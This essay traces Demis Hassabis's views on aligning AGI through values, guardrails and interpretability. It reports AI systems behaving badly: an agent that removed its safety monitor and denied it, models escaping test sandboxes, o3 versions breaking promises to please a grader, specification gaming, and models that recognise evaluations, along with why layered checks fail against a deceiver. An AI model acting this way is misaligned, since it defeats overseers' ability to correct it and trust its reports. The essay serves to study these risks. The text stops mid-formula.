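# Demis Hassabis on what aligning AGI requires: values, guardrails and understanding

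## What Hassabis said in 2015 and what had changed by 2026

Demis Hassabis is a British computer scientist who co-founded the artificial intelligence company DeepMind in 2010, after playing competitive chess in his youth, designing video games and earning a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, according to *Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015), an account of a public lecture Hassabis gave at the British Museum. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. On 5 August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google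 DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

The company aimed from the start to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of 14 July 2026, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. In his 2015 lecture, he gave IBM's Deep Blue as an example of a system that falls short of AGI. It beat the world chess champion in 1997, but nothing in its code would have helped it play noughts and crosses.

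Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the values that its designers and users intend. A guardrail is a limit on what a system may do. Developers can set one through training, software around the model, or rules about who may use it and for what. A guardrail can still work when alignment has failed. For example, a program with bad goals does less damage if it has no internet connection.

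Hassabis tends to divide the dangers of advanced AI into two kinds. People may use it to do harm, and a system may escape the control of the people running it. In the July 2026 essay, he described cybersecurity as a problem already here and said nuclear and biological risks might soon follow. These are largely risks of misuse. He saw problems of control "on the horizon" as systems become more agentic (able to carry out long tasks on their own) and recursively self-improving (able to help build better versions of themselves).

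Misuse and loss of control need different remedies. An AI system that does exactly what its user wants is in one sense well aligned, but it is dangerous if the user is designing a pathogen, so preventing misuse depends mostly on guardrails. In loss of control, the system's own goals have gone wrong, so good values would help most, with guardrails as the fallback. Understanding how the system works helps with both problems, because without it nobody can tell whether the system has acquired the intended values or whether the guardrails will work.

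### 2015: decades in hand

In 2015 Hassabis was mostly responding to other people's alarm about AI. The physicist Stephen Hawking had told the BBC that AI could end mankind, and Elon Musk, an investor in DeepMind, had also raised concerns. In the BBC's *Google's Demis Hassabis*, an interview with Kamal Ahmed, Hassabis called the Terminator films extremely unrealistic and said he was less concerned about people who set out to build weapons than about "unintended things - something you might have missed".

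This is an engineer's fear, that a machine will competently pursue the goal it was given and do damage its builder forgot to rule out. If that is the danger, the remedy is to learn how to give machines goals properly, and Hassabis told Ahmed that the field needed much more empirical work on this. Researchers had to find out what values machines should have and how to build their "goal systems", the parts that determine what a machine tries to achieve. He expected this understanding to come "over the next decade".

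Until then, Hassabis said, nobody would know what to put into a regulatory framework, so it was "much too early to think about regulation". He contrasted AI with embryology, where a society can look at a physical procedure and ask whether it wants it. Nobody could yet identify what there was to permit or forbid in AI.

The 2015 argument therefore put research first, then rules, with truly powerful systems arriving long after both. It worked only if those systems were far off. *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015), a short essay by DeepMind's three co-founders for the website Edge, relied on the same assumption. They wrote that human-level AI was not just around the corner, that it would take "a generation of talented researchers", and that the wait would give the field some time to deal with the safety and ethical questions. Because all three signed the essay,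 its wording cannot safely be attributed to Hassabis alone, but he made much the same case on his own. At the British Museum that November, Bell reported, he said human-level AI was "many decades away" but wanted the debate to start anyway.

Probably nobody meant the forecasts of a generation and "many decades" literally, though read that way they differ, at perhaps 25 years and 50 or more. DeepMind then had about 150 researchers, and one of its best results was a program that taught itself overnight to play the Atari game Breakout better than people do.

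In the meantime, DeepMind was to rely on internal checks. Hassabis told the museum audience that he had sold to Google partly because its leaders liked the idea of an ethics committee, and that DeepMind had already ruled out military and intelligence applications. When someone asked whether the code DeepMind published might fall into the wrong hands, he replied that the company published almost everything and would consider exceptions case by case.

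### 2018 to 2023

In March 2018 Hassabis took questions at University College London after a screening of a documentary about AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that had beaten an elite player at the board game Go. According to AFP's report, *DeepMind boss admits 'risks' of AI* (2018), he listed the questions that remained open: how to control these systems, what values we want in them, how to deploy them and what to use them for. The list is close to the one from 2015, but he described the questions differently. He had told the BBC that goals and values were a subject for empirical work, with answers due in about a decade. In 2018 he called them "interesting and difficult philosophical questions" and gave no date. The change may not mean much, since this was a remark at a film screening.

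Hassabis gave his next, much sharper warning in an interview for Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023). He said he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", a reference to Facebook's old motto about releasing technology first and fixing it later. He said AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage human civilisation, and that many of the people experimenting with it "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". His 2015 warning had concerned a risk that a careful builder might overlook, but this one was about careless builders and was addressed to his competitors.

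In 2015 Hassabis told the museum audience that Hawking had seemed "quite reassured" after the two of them had a long talk. In May 2023 Hassabis signed a one-sentence public statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, which ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

### The essay of July 2026 and the months after it

In a July 2026 essay, published while he was still chief executive, Hassabis wrote that AGI is "probably only a few short years away", with an impact perhaps ten times that of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He was confident that people can deal with the technical risks if they give themselves enough time, but he wrote, "Currently, as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that." He blamed an intense commercial and geopolitical race.

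His remedy is a standards body for the most capable models, which he calls frontier models. The United States would set it up like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices Wall Street under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose the benchmark scores above which a model counts as a frontier model.

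At first, laboratories would voluntarily share frontier models up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous capabilities and deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market, wherever it was developed and whether it was closed or open. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

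In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he said he hoped the watchdog would be operating before the end of the year. Although he had once published almost everything, he now thought that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber capabilities and far more serious biological and nuclear ones.

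There was also a political reason for haste. A month earlier, the Trump administration had used an export-control order to freeze the most powerful models of Anthropic, a rival laboratory, overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". A laboratory chief who asked for regulation in the summer of 2026 was therefore also asking for protection from improvised regulation. Hassabis's plan also suits laboratories fairly well, since they would help develop the first tests. His change of mind on regulation is thus weaker evidence about the size of the danger than it first appears, although this doesn't make the plan a bad one.

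Hassabis held the same position after changing jobs. *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reports that, at a summit King Charles convened in Scotland on 17 September, he again said AGI was a few years away. None of the executives there publicly committed to any change.

By the time Hassabis spoke in Dublin on 14 October, AI agents had carried out real hacks, and models from other companies had escaped their developers' closed test environments. He called the incidents "early warning shots" and said they were minor only because the systems "aren't that powerful yet". The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) also reported his view that they could become major over the next couple of years unless companies and governments did more. In July, when he was particularly concerned about the spread of open-source models, he had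 used "warning shots" for AI-driven cyber risks in general, but in October he applied the phrase to systems acting on their own.

Hassabis suggested that in the near term developers should probably test new models offline first, according to an AFP report in CR Hoy's *La IA podría causar “incidentes graves” en uno o dos años* (2026). He thought an international framework would be necessary in the longer run.

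On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems, a position set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Hassabis reposted Burnham's statement on AI policy. He added that human oversight and safety standards that adjust over time were essential as AI development speeds up, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026).

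### Time, regulation and understanding

Hassabis's forecast has changed the most. A generation from 2015 would end around 2040 or later, while "a few short years" from 2026 would end around 2030. His standard is no easier to meet, since "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has" is at least as demanding as the human-level intelligence he spoke of in 2015. The shorter forecast damages his original argument more than an ordinary forecasting error would, because his case for safety depended on having time. In the BBC interview he wanted the debate to start decades early "so we have the answers in place well ahead of time". By 2026, laboratories and governments might have to agree to slow down to get that time.

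In 2015 Hassabis said it was "much too early" for regulation and that nobody knew what the right things to regulate were. By 2026 he was proposing a test that a company must pass before it can deploy its model in the United States. His plan addresses his earlier objection by leaving the choice of tests to a body of experts, who would revise them perhaps every quarter and drop those that models had outgrown. In Dublin he again asked for a certification process that "can quickly change depending on where the technology goes".

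This is arguably a decent answer to the problem he raised in 2015, because if nobody knows the right rules, it helps to have people who can keep rewriting them. A sceptic would reply that a compulsory test is only as good as the knowledge of what to test for, and Hassabis himself says that this kind of knowledge is lagging.

In 2015 Hassabis expected understanding to come before rules. The decade he allowed for work on goals and values ended in 2025, and in summer 2026 he wrote that "advances on the frontier are outpacing our understanding of the technology". The first remark was about goals and values, while the second was about the technology as a whole. Researchers may well have learned a great deal about goals since 2015 and still have fallen behind, if capability grew faster than they could study it. But the rules that were supposed to follow from understanding now have to make up for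 the lack of it.

A smaller change in how Hassabis described AI fits with this. In 2015 and 2018 he said AI was like other powerful technologies, with risks that depend on how it is used. In 2026 he wrote that AGI "cannot be compared to standard technological breakthroughs" such as the internet, and compared it to electricity and fire instead.

Much of Hassabis's position has not changed. He has always expected AI to bring enormous benefits, for disease and climate in 2015 and for drugs, clean energy and new materials in 2026, and has always made them conditional on responsible use. He still worries that regulators could go too far. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reported his call in Dublin for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities. At the end of the July essay, he returns to his 2018 view that society must decide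 how to use AI, and leaves the question of what values to live by to more people than technologists.

Hassabis also still worries about overlooked details. In 2015 he spoke of "something you might have missed", and in 2026 of "unknown issues that will only become clearer over time". This worry is in tension with a short timetable, because such problems tend to appear only once a system is running. His answer in 2026 is to test harder and, if necessary, to slow down together. He does not propose to stop building AGI in any of these statements.

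## Can AI systems be taught the right values and goals?

Hassabis's thinking about goals comes largely from games. DeepMind built its early systems with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The rule that assigns the score, called the reward function, defines what the system learns to seek. In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis described how little else DeepMind's first Atari player needed. It received the score and about 20,000 pixels from the screen, but nobody told it where the ball was or how to play well. It lost at Pong 21–0 for what felt to him like six months, though he said it may have been two, before it won a point and later whole games.

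Most things people want from an AI system, such as honesty or good advice for a worried patient, have no numerical score. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Demis Hassabis* (2024), Hassabis said that a reward function is "extremely easy to specify" in a game but "can be a lot harder" to specify for real-world problems, because the goal has to be general yet specific enough to point the system in the right direction. He thought this was usually manageable for scientific problems. He said at Stanford that protein folding gave AlphaFold's designers a clear objective, to minimise the protein's free energy.

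A reward function that is only slightly wrong can fail completely. In a well-known experiment, DeepMind researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking the block raises that face by one block's height, but so does turning the block upside down on the table. Flipping is easier than stacking, so the arm learned to flip the block.

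This is specification gaming, scoring well on the stated goal while missing what its author meant. A programmer can patch the reward, for example by requiring the red block to touch the top of the blue one, but each patch is another attempt to state the goal and may leave another gap. An upside-down block is easy to see, but a gap in a reward for keeping customers satisfied, for instance, would be much harder to spot. Hassabis worried in 2015 that a builder might miss this kind of thing.

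### How developers teach values

Developers could teach an AI system a goal instead of writing it down. "They learn by demonstration. They learn by teaching," Hassabis said of AI systems in a 2025 *60 Minutes* interview, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. He said developers have to provide "a value system and a guidance", with guardrails around them, as parents do when teaching a child.

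With chatbots, the teaching usually starts after a model has learned to predict text from a huge collection of human writing. People write or select good answers to many kinds of request, including polite refusals of requests the model should turn down. Training then makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. The model picks up some values by imitation, but people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

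Developers therefore collect comparisons as well. The model produces two answers to the same request, A and B, and a person picks the better one. From a large number of these choices, developers train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a number, r. They usually assume that the two numbers determine how likely a person is to prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

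If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference counts, so rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these percentages fit the choices people made.

The reward model then serves as the reward function for reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the language model's earlier behaviour, because otherwise it tends to learn odd answers that the reward model overrates. This is the same problem as in the flipped block example. For programming and mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

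With this method nobody has to define honesty, which solves much of the problem Hassabis described to Patel. But the reward model predicts what raters choose, and raters make mistakes. If they prefer a confident wrong answer, or one that flatters them, that answer gets the higher score. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that chatbots have drawn growing criticism for flattering their users.

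A rater's choice between two answers also carries very little information. Hassabis said at Stanford that when human testers say yes or no, their grounding in the real world reaches the model "in a very low bandwidth way". He was explaining why language models understand the world as well as they do, but the limit applies to values too, because the choice leaves out the rater's reasons.

In a video interview recorded the day after one of Google's I/O developer conferences, Hassabis said that Google DeepMind establishes values in its Gemini models through reinforcement learning and other late-stage training. Users can then add their own preferences to that base personality, such as a more positive or more direct tone. This division seems sensible, but the values he listed were being helpful, useful and succinct, and a system could have all three while helping someone do harm. They fall some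 way short of the morality that he told 60 Minutes developers could teach.

### The comparison with a child

The comparison with a child accurately describes the method. Parents teach kindness without a complete definition of it. They show examples, correct mistakes and count on the child to apply the lesson in new situations, and in the meantime they keep the child away from the road. A language model has one advantage over a child, because it has processed far more writing about right and wrong than any child will read.

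A model may lack a reason to care. A child is usually born with some sympathy for others and a strong wish for its parents' affection, and it spends years among people it can hurt and who can hurt it. Parents build on all of this, mostly without noticing, but developers cannot assume that a model has any of it. They can train a model to behave sympathetically, but a model that had only learned what earns a high score would behave the same way. Parents see a mild version of this problem when a child shares toys only while an adult is in the room. Most children grow out of it, but nobody has enough experience with advanced AI to expect that it will too.

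Hassabis told 60 Minutes that "we don't program that in" when discussing skills that AI systems acquire in training and that surprise their developers. If training can produce unplanned skills, it can presumably produce unplanned goals too.

Teaching also depends on a teacher who can tell good work from bad. Patel asked Hassabis what would happen when a system proposes a million-line change to a program that no person can fully understand, let alone label as acceptable. Hassabis said the subject needed its own discussion, then listed stricter tests for deception, secure environments for experiments, narrow AI tools to help scientists analyse the more general system, and research into that system's internal concepts. These methods check and contain a system, and may well be what is needed, but they do not provide a way to teach it when people can't judge its work.

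### Whether training produces the goals that trainers intend

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think attempts to teach AI systems the right values will fail. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training does not reliably produce the goals trainers intend. Training selects for behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same good behaviour during training. People who make this argument often point to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans ended up with a taste for sex and sugar, then invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. An AI system might similarly come to seek something that only accompanied high reward in training, and the difference might show only when the system had options it never had in training.

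This objection goes deeper than specification gaming, because a system can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward, whereas DeepMind's researchers gave the robot arm the wrong one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention two older cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A program rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead. A pneumonia detector learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray rather than signs of the disease.

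How much a wrong goal matters depends on what the system can do, and a chatbot with slightly wrong goals is mostly a nuisance. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates the claim that superintelligent AI agents might become able to disempower humanity permanently from the claim that they might be motivated to do it. He asks people who find the claim about ability silly to suppose that the ability exists and judge the claim about motivation separately. Hassabis similarly told Patel in 2024 that the systems of the day were not dangerous but that those a few years later might be.

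The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that developers, unlike evolution, can look ahead, test their systems before releasing them and retrain them when they go wrong. Developers also start with models that have already learned a great deal about how people think one should behave. They do not need to get the values perfect at the first attempt, because it may be enough if the system keeps accepting correction while they fix the rest. This reply works only if developers can tell a system that has the intended goals from one that behaves well for some other reason.

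Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built a test for one such reason. An automated process, the grader, scores a model's answers, and they call the model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, so the researchers had to make the model believe that the two differed.

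They did this with fiction. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then worked on ordinary programming tasks. If the copy that "knows" the grader likes double marks uses them much more often than the other copy does, the model is siding with the grader. (The researchers expressed the gap in log-odds, because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.)

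The documents had to describe a disagreement between the grader and users. In early trials with only one party's preference in the documents, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a change in behaviour didn't show which party the model was trying to please. The researchers also tested the method on three models, each trained to please a different party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time.

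They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers. The results changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

The most troubling results come from a test of honesty in which the model can complete a task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

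Højmark and colleagues give Yudkowsky and Soares some solid support. Reinforcement learning made this model more responsive to its grader and less responsive to the people the grader was supposed to represent. The study used versions of o3 without safety training and measured behaviour only on the kinds of task tested, so it does not show that the released o3 behaves this way. But the researchers doubt that standard alignment training would prevent it. A model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks, so training has nothing to penalise. When developers catch bad behaviour and train against it, the model may learn only what graders penalise in that setting.

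Specification gaming seems to make the problem worse. The researchers also studied versions of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on tests. The average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating versions. A faulty reward may therefore cause harm beyond the particular trick it encourages.

This evidence is also somewhat encouraging for Hassabis. Developers can train the same model twice, with opposite beliefs about what they reward, and measure the difference, which parents cannot do with a child. They can also repeat the test throughout training. It would still be rash to assume that a model has learned the values its developers tried to teach it, but they have at least one decent way to find out if it has not.

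### When values and instructions conflict

Even a model with good values will sometimes receive instructions that conflict with them. In his remarks to Patel, Hassabis leaned towards human control. He said that developers have to make sure systems are "understandable and controllable", and that he would ideally pause training if a system did something its developers had explicitly said they didn't want and then lied about it. He singled out honesty because a system that reliably reveals what it thinks could help people understand the rest of its behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Constantin reports that one of the company's agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

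Several companies have written down how their models should handle such conflicts. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

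OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. Outside the firm safety limits, then, values mainly help a model interpret instructions and fill gaps in them, but do not give it a general licence to overrule people.

A harder case is an instruction that the person giving it may later regret. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model can warn a user who is about to send an angry email that they might regret it, but it should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. OpenAI wants the model to treat instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself the same way. The model should also support attempts to oversee, correct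 or shut it down, and state any disagreement openly.

Mowshowitz likes the new passage on oversight but complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. This criticism is fair because the Spec is meant to guide training, and easy examples fit many sets of values equally well.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, puts more emphasis on human control, ranking it above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task if it can only succeed by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

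By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more emphasis on character and virtue, whereas OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action. Anthropic's approach is closer to Hassabis's picture of raising a child. Good character should help in situations that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But this approach depends more on whether training produced the character the developers wanted.

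There is a strong case for letting human control take priority over a model's own values while developers remain unsure what those values are. Accepting correction will occasionally lead to a worse outcome if the model's values are good, but it may be the only way to repair bad ones. This doesn't mean a model should obey everyone, which would be dangerous because some users want help with terrible things. A model can refuse to help design a pathogen without resisting the people who oversee it. Developers can fix a mistaken refusal later, whereas a model that mistakenly resists them might stop them from fixing anything.

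However, developers have to use the same imperfect methods to teach a model to be willing to accept correction. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A reward-seeking model might accept correction for as long as it expected a grader to reward this, and its developers would have little idea what it would do after that.

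## Guardrails that hold and systems that can be understood

Training may leave a model with goals its developers never intended, so Hassabis also wants limits that hold when this happens. In Perrigo's interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), he said people must be able to control AI systems, understand what they are doing and set guardrails "that are not movable by very highly capable systems that are self improving". He called this an extremely difficult challenge. He said on Fridman's podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, 2025) that nobody knew how controllable such systems would be, and that research on the risks probably needed ten times more effort.

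A system that helps build its successor could weaken the successor's guardrails in several ways. If a guardrail is only a trained habit of refusing certain requests, a system that chooses the next model's training data could weaken it, even by accident. A guardrail in separate software is safer, if the system cannot edit that software. At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some of his engineers no longer wrote code and only edited what a model wrote, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. A laboratory that works this way could easily end up with models writing the code for their own guardrails.

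Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that Hassabis has called today's AI agents a "practice run" for AGI. That practice run has already included a failure of the kind he meant, when the OpenAI agent moved a guardrail by removing its safety monitor.

### Containment and deception

The simplest guardrail is to confine the system. Hassabis told Patel in 2024 that he saw a lot of promise in "hardened sandboxes", closed computing environments with security "both to keep the AI in and to keep hackers out", where researchers could experiment more freely. He expected laboratories to want air gaps, or complete separation from other networks, within about three to five years.

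On Google DeepMind's podcast in 2024, Hassabis said that nobody yet knew how to contain an AGI, and that sandboxes and normal security would be enough for intermediate systems but not for one smarter than people. A sandbox blocks the escape routes its builders have thought of. It also has to let answers out for the system to be useful, and people act on those answers. In Dublin in October 2026, he mentioned escapes from test environments by systems he considered not very powerful, so ordinary sandboxes may be failing earlier than he expected.

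In 2024 Hassabis hoped that people would have better ideas by the time AGI arrived, perhaps including AI tools that monitor the next generation of AI. Such tools would save a great deal of human effort, but somebody would have to trust them. He made a similar point to Fridman about using AI to give early warning of biological or nuclear misuse, which works only if that AI is reliable. A monitor weaker than the model it checks may be easier to trust but miss what the model is doing, while an equally strong monitor may share the model's faults.

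On the same 2024 podcast, Hassabis said deception was the first dangerous capability to test for, ahead of self-replication, because nobody can trust the other tests of a system that deceives its testers. Suppose, for example, that a harmful plan has to get past three checks, and each check misses one such plan in ten. If the checks fail independently, one plan in a thousand gets past all three. But a system that knows when people are checking it could fool all three for the same reason. Close to one plan in ten might then get through, and adding a fourth check of the same kind would hardly help.

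He later told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that "nobody should be building systems that are capable of deception", because such systems could get around other safeguards. Taken literally, this standard is probably impossible to meet, because a model that can write a convincing villain and predict what a reader will believe already has most of the skills that lying requires. It makes more sense to ask whether a model tends to deceive people when it has something to gain.

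The tests in the July 2026 essay are closer to this. Hassabis proposed that the standards body measure dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and test agents for attempts to bypass guardrails and for "signs of deception". It would also check that developers watermark AI-generated images and that their models produce "human-readable output tokens" (words or parts of words), so that people can follow the reasoning. The body would eventually write its own tests and keep them from the laboratories, since a developer who has seen a test can train a model to pass it.

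Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The request to keep those steps readable matters because a developer might get better or cheaper results by letting a model reason in symbols that mean nothing to people. Hassabis told Stebbings that this "would introduce a new vulnerability". He thought most leading laboratories would agree, but a laboratory that kept its models' reasoning readable could fall behind rivals that did not, which is a good argument for applying the rule to everyone.

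### What Google DeepMind does

Hassabis says little about method in his interviews. Researchers at his company have published far more on it, most fully in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* by Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025). Fortune covered the 145-page paper for its warning of threats that could "permanently destroy humanity". The proposals are the researchers' own, although they fit closely with what Hassabis has said.

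To prevent misuse, they propose finding out which dangerous things a model can do, then restricting who can use those abilities, training the model to refuse harmful requests and watching for abuse. Developers also have to stop thieves from copying the model, because a thief can remove most of the other protections.

Shah and colleagues describe two lines of defence against a model with bad goals. The first is to train a model that behaves well, with AI systems helping people to judge work too complicated for them alone. For example, one copy of a model might point out flaws in another copy's answer. The second is for cases where this training has failed, and developers treat the model as a bank treats an employee who might be stealing. They give it only the access it needs, monitor what it does and have people review anything suspicious. Interpretability, research that explains a model's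 behaviour from its internal workings, would strengthen both lines, but developers can follow the plan without first understanding a model completely.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets out when protections must become stricter. It defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, for instance by giving substantial help with a biological attack. The company regularly tests whether its models are getting close to one. A revision in September 2025 gave more attention to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

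The company has acknowledged an important gap in the framework. When it revised the document in February 2025, it proposed automated monitoring for models that might reason their way around human control, but said it did not expect this monitoring to remain sufficient as models got better at such reasoning. Hassabis's immovable guardrail is therefore still a research aim. For now, his company has a set of guardrails that it hopes will not all fail at once, and it has committed to adding more as models improve. It also decides for itself whether a model has reached a critical level. In his July essay, Hassabis proposes giving outsiders part of that decision.

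### How much understanding is enough?

In 2024 Patel asked Hassabis what would have to be true of a model that might set off an explosion of self-improvement before he would be comfortable continuing to develop it. Hassabis replied that people needed to understand these systems much better before he could even say what to check. He wanted "ideally formal proofs" but expected these to be hard to get, so he would settle for "at least empirical bounds around what these systems can do".

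Engineers need to understand an AI system to build guardrails that hold, just as they need to know roughly how high an animal can jump to build a fence that contains it. They have to learn what the system can do by testing it, proving things about it or examining its internals.

Testing can put an upper limit on how often a system is likely to misbehave, but a very low limit takes a very large number of trials. Suppose a system goes through 3,000 independent trials without misbehaving. If its true rate of misbehaviour is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^3000, which falls below 5% when p is above about 0.1%. The testers can then be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. In general, n trials without misbehaviour give a bound of about 3/n. A system that handles a million requests a day could meet the 0.1% bound and still misbehave almost a thousand times a day. If a single failure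 could be catastrophic, the testers might want a bound of one in a billion, which would take about three billion trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in trials as in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance. This makes the assumption harder to rely on, though it does not mean the models behaved differently in the two cases.

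A proof would avoid the problem because it covers every case. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe how such a proof might work in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach needs a mathematical model of the part of the world that the AI system affects, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will stay within them. For an insulin pump, for example, the model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, and the statement of acceptable outcomes would set the lowest safe blood sugar level. The verifier would then have to prove that the controller could not choose any sequence of doses that would take the patient's blood sugar below that level.

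This approach is attractive because the proof would hold even if the controller were deceptive, so nobody has to know the controller's goals. Hassabis seems to agree, since he said on the 2024 podcast that he hoped personalised AI systems would one day be built on provably safe designs.

But the guarantee applies to the mathematical model, and the patient might have a condition that the model leaves out. Blood sugar is also an easy case. For an assistant that talks to millions of people, somebody would have to describe human society in equations and define harm precisely enough for a computer to check, which is a harder version of the problem of writing a reward function. Finding the proofs is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024, because AI systems have become very good at producing proofs that a computer can check, but they cannot supply a correct description of the world in the same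 way.

Mathematical proofs look more promising for guardrails than for models. The sandbox around a model is ordinary software that people write to do something specific, and engineers have proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification says. A similar proof for a sandbox would rule out whole classes of escape, even if nobody understood the model inside. It would not rule out escapes through a faulty chip or with the help of a person whom the model persuades to let it out.

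For most present uses of AI, medicine is a reasonable precedent for relying on partial understanding. Doctors used general anaesthetics safely for well over a century without knowing exactly how they work, relying on trials, dosage limits and careful monitoring. The comparison fails for a system that might deceive its developers, because an anaesthetic does not act differently in a trial. The more a system can recognise a test and has reason to pass it, the more its developers need some evidence that does not come from its behaviour.

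Specialists have not agreed on how much evidence would be enough. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell published, Hassabis said the leading scientists "definitely wouldn't agree on a short list" of the checks and balances needed.

### Looking inside

Hassabis calls interpretability research "virtual brain analytics". In conversation with Patel, he compared it to fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and to recording from single neurons. He thought interpretability techniques were not yet good enough and was encouraging his friends in computational neuroscience to work on them. Amodei, who also has a background in neuroscience, made the same comparison at Davos.

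AI researchers have better access to their systems than the comparison suggests. A brain scan blurs together the activity of huge numbers of neurons, whereas a developer can record every number inside a model, change one and run the same request again. But the comparison is also discouraging, because neuroscientists have scanned brains for decades and still cannot reliably tell from a scan whether someone is lying. Like neuroscientists, AI researchers have to work out what the activity they record means, even though they can record a model's activity with little difficulty.

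One popular method uses sparse autoencoders. At any moment, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, x, and each number usually plays a part in many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller piece of machinery that learns to rewrite the list as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

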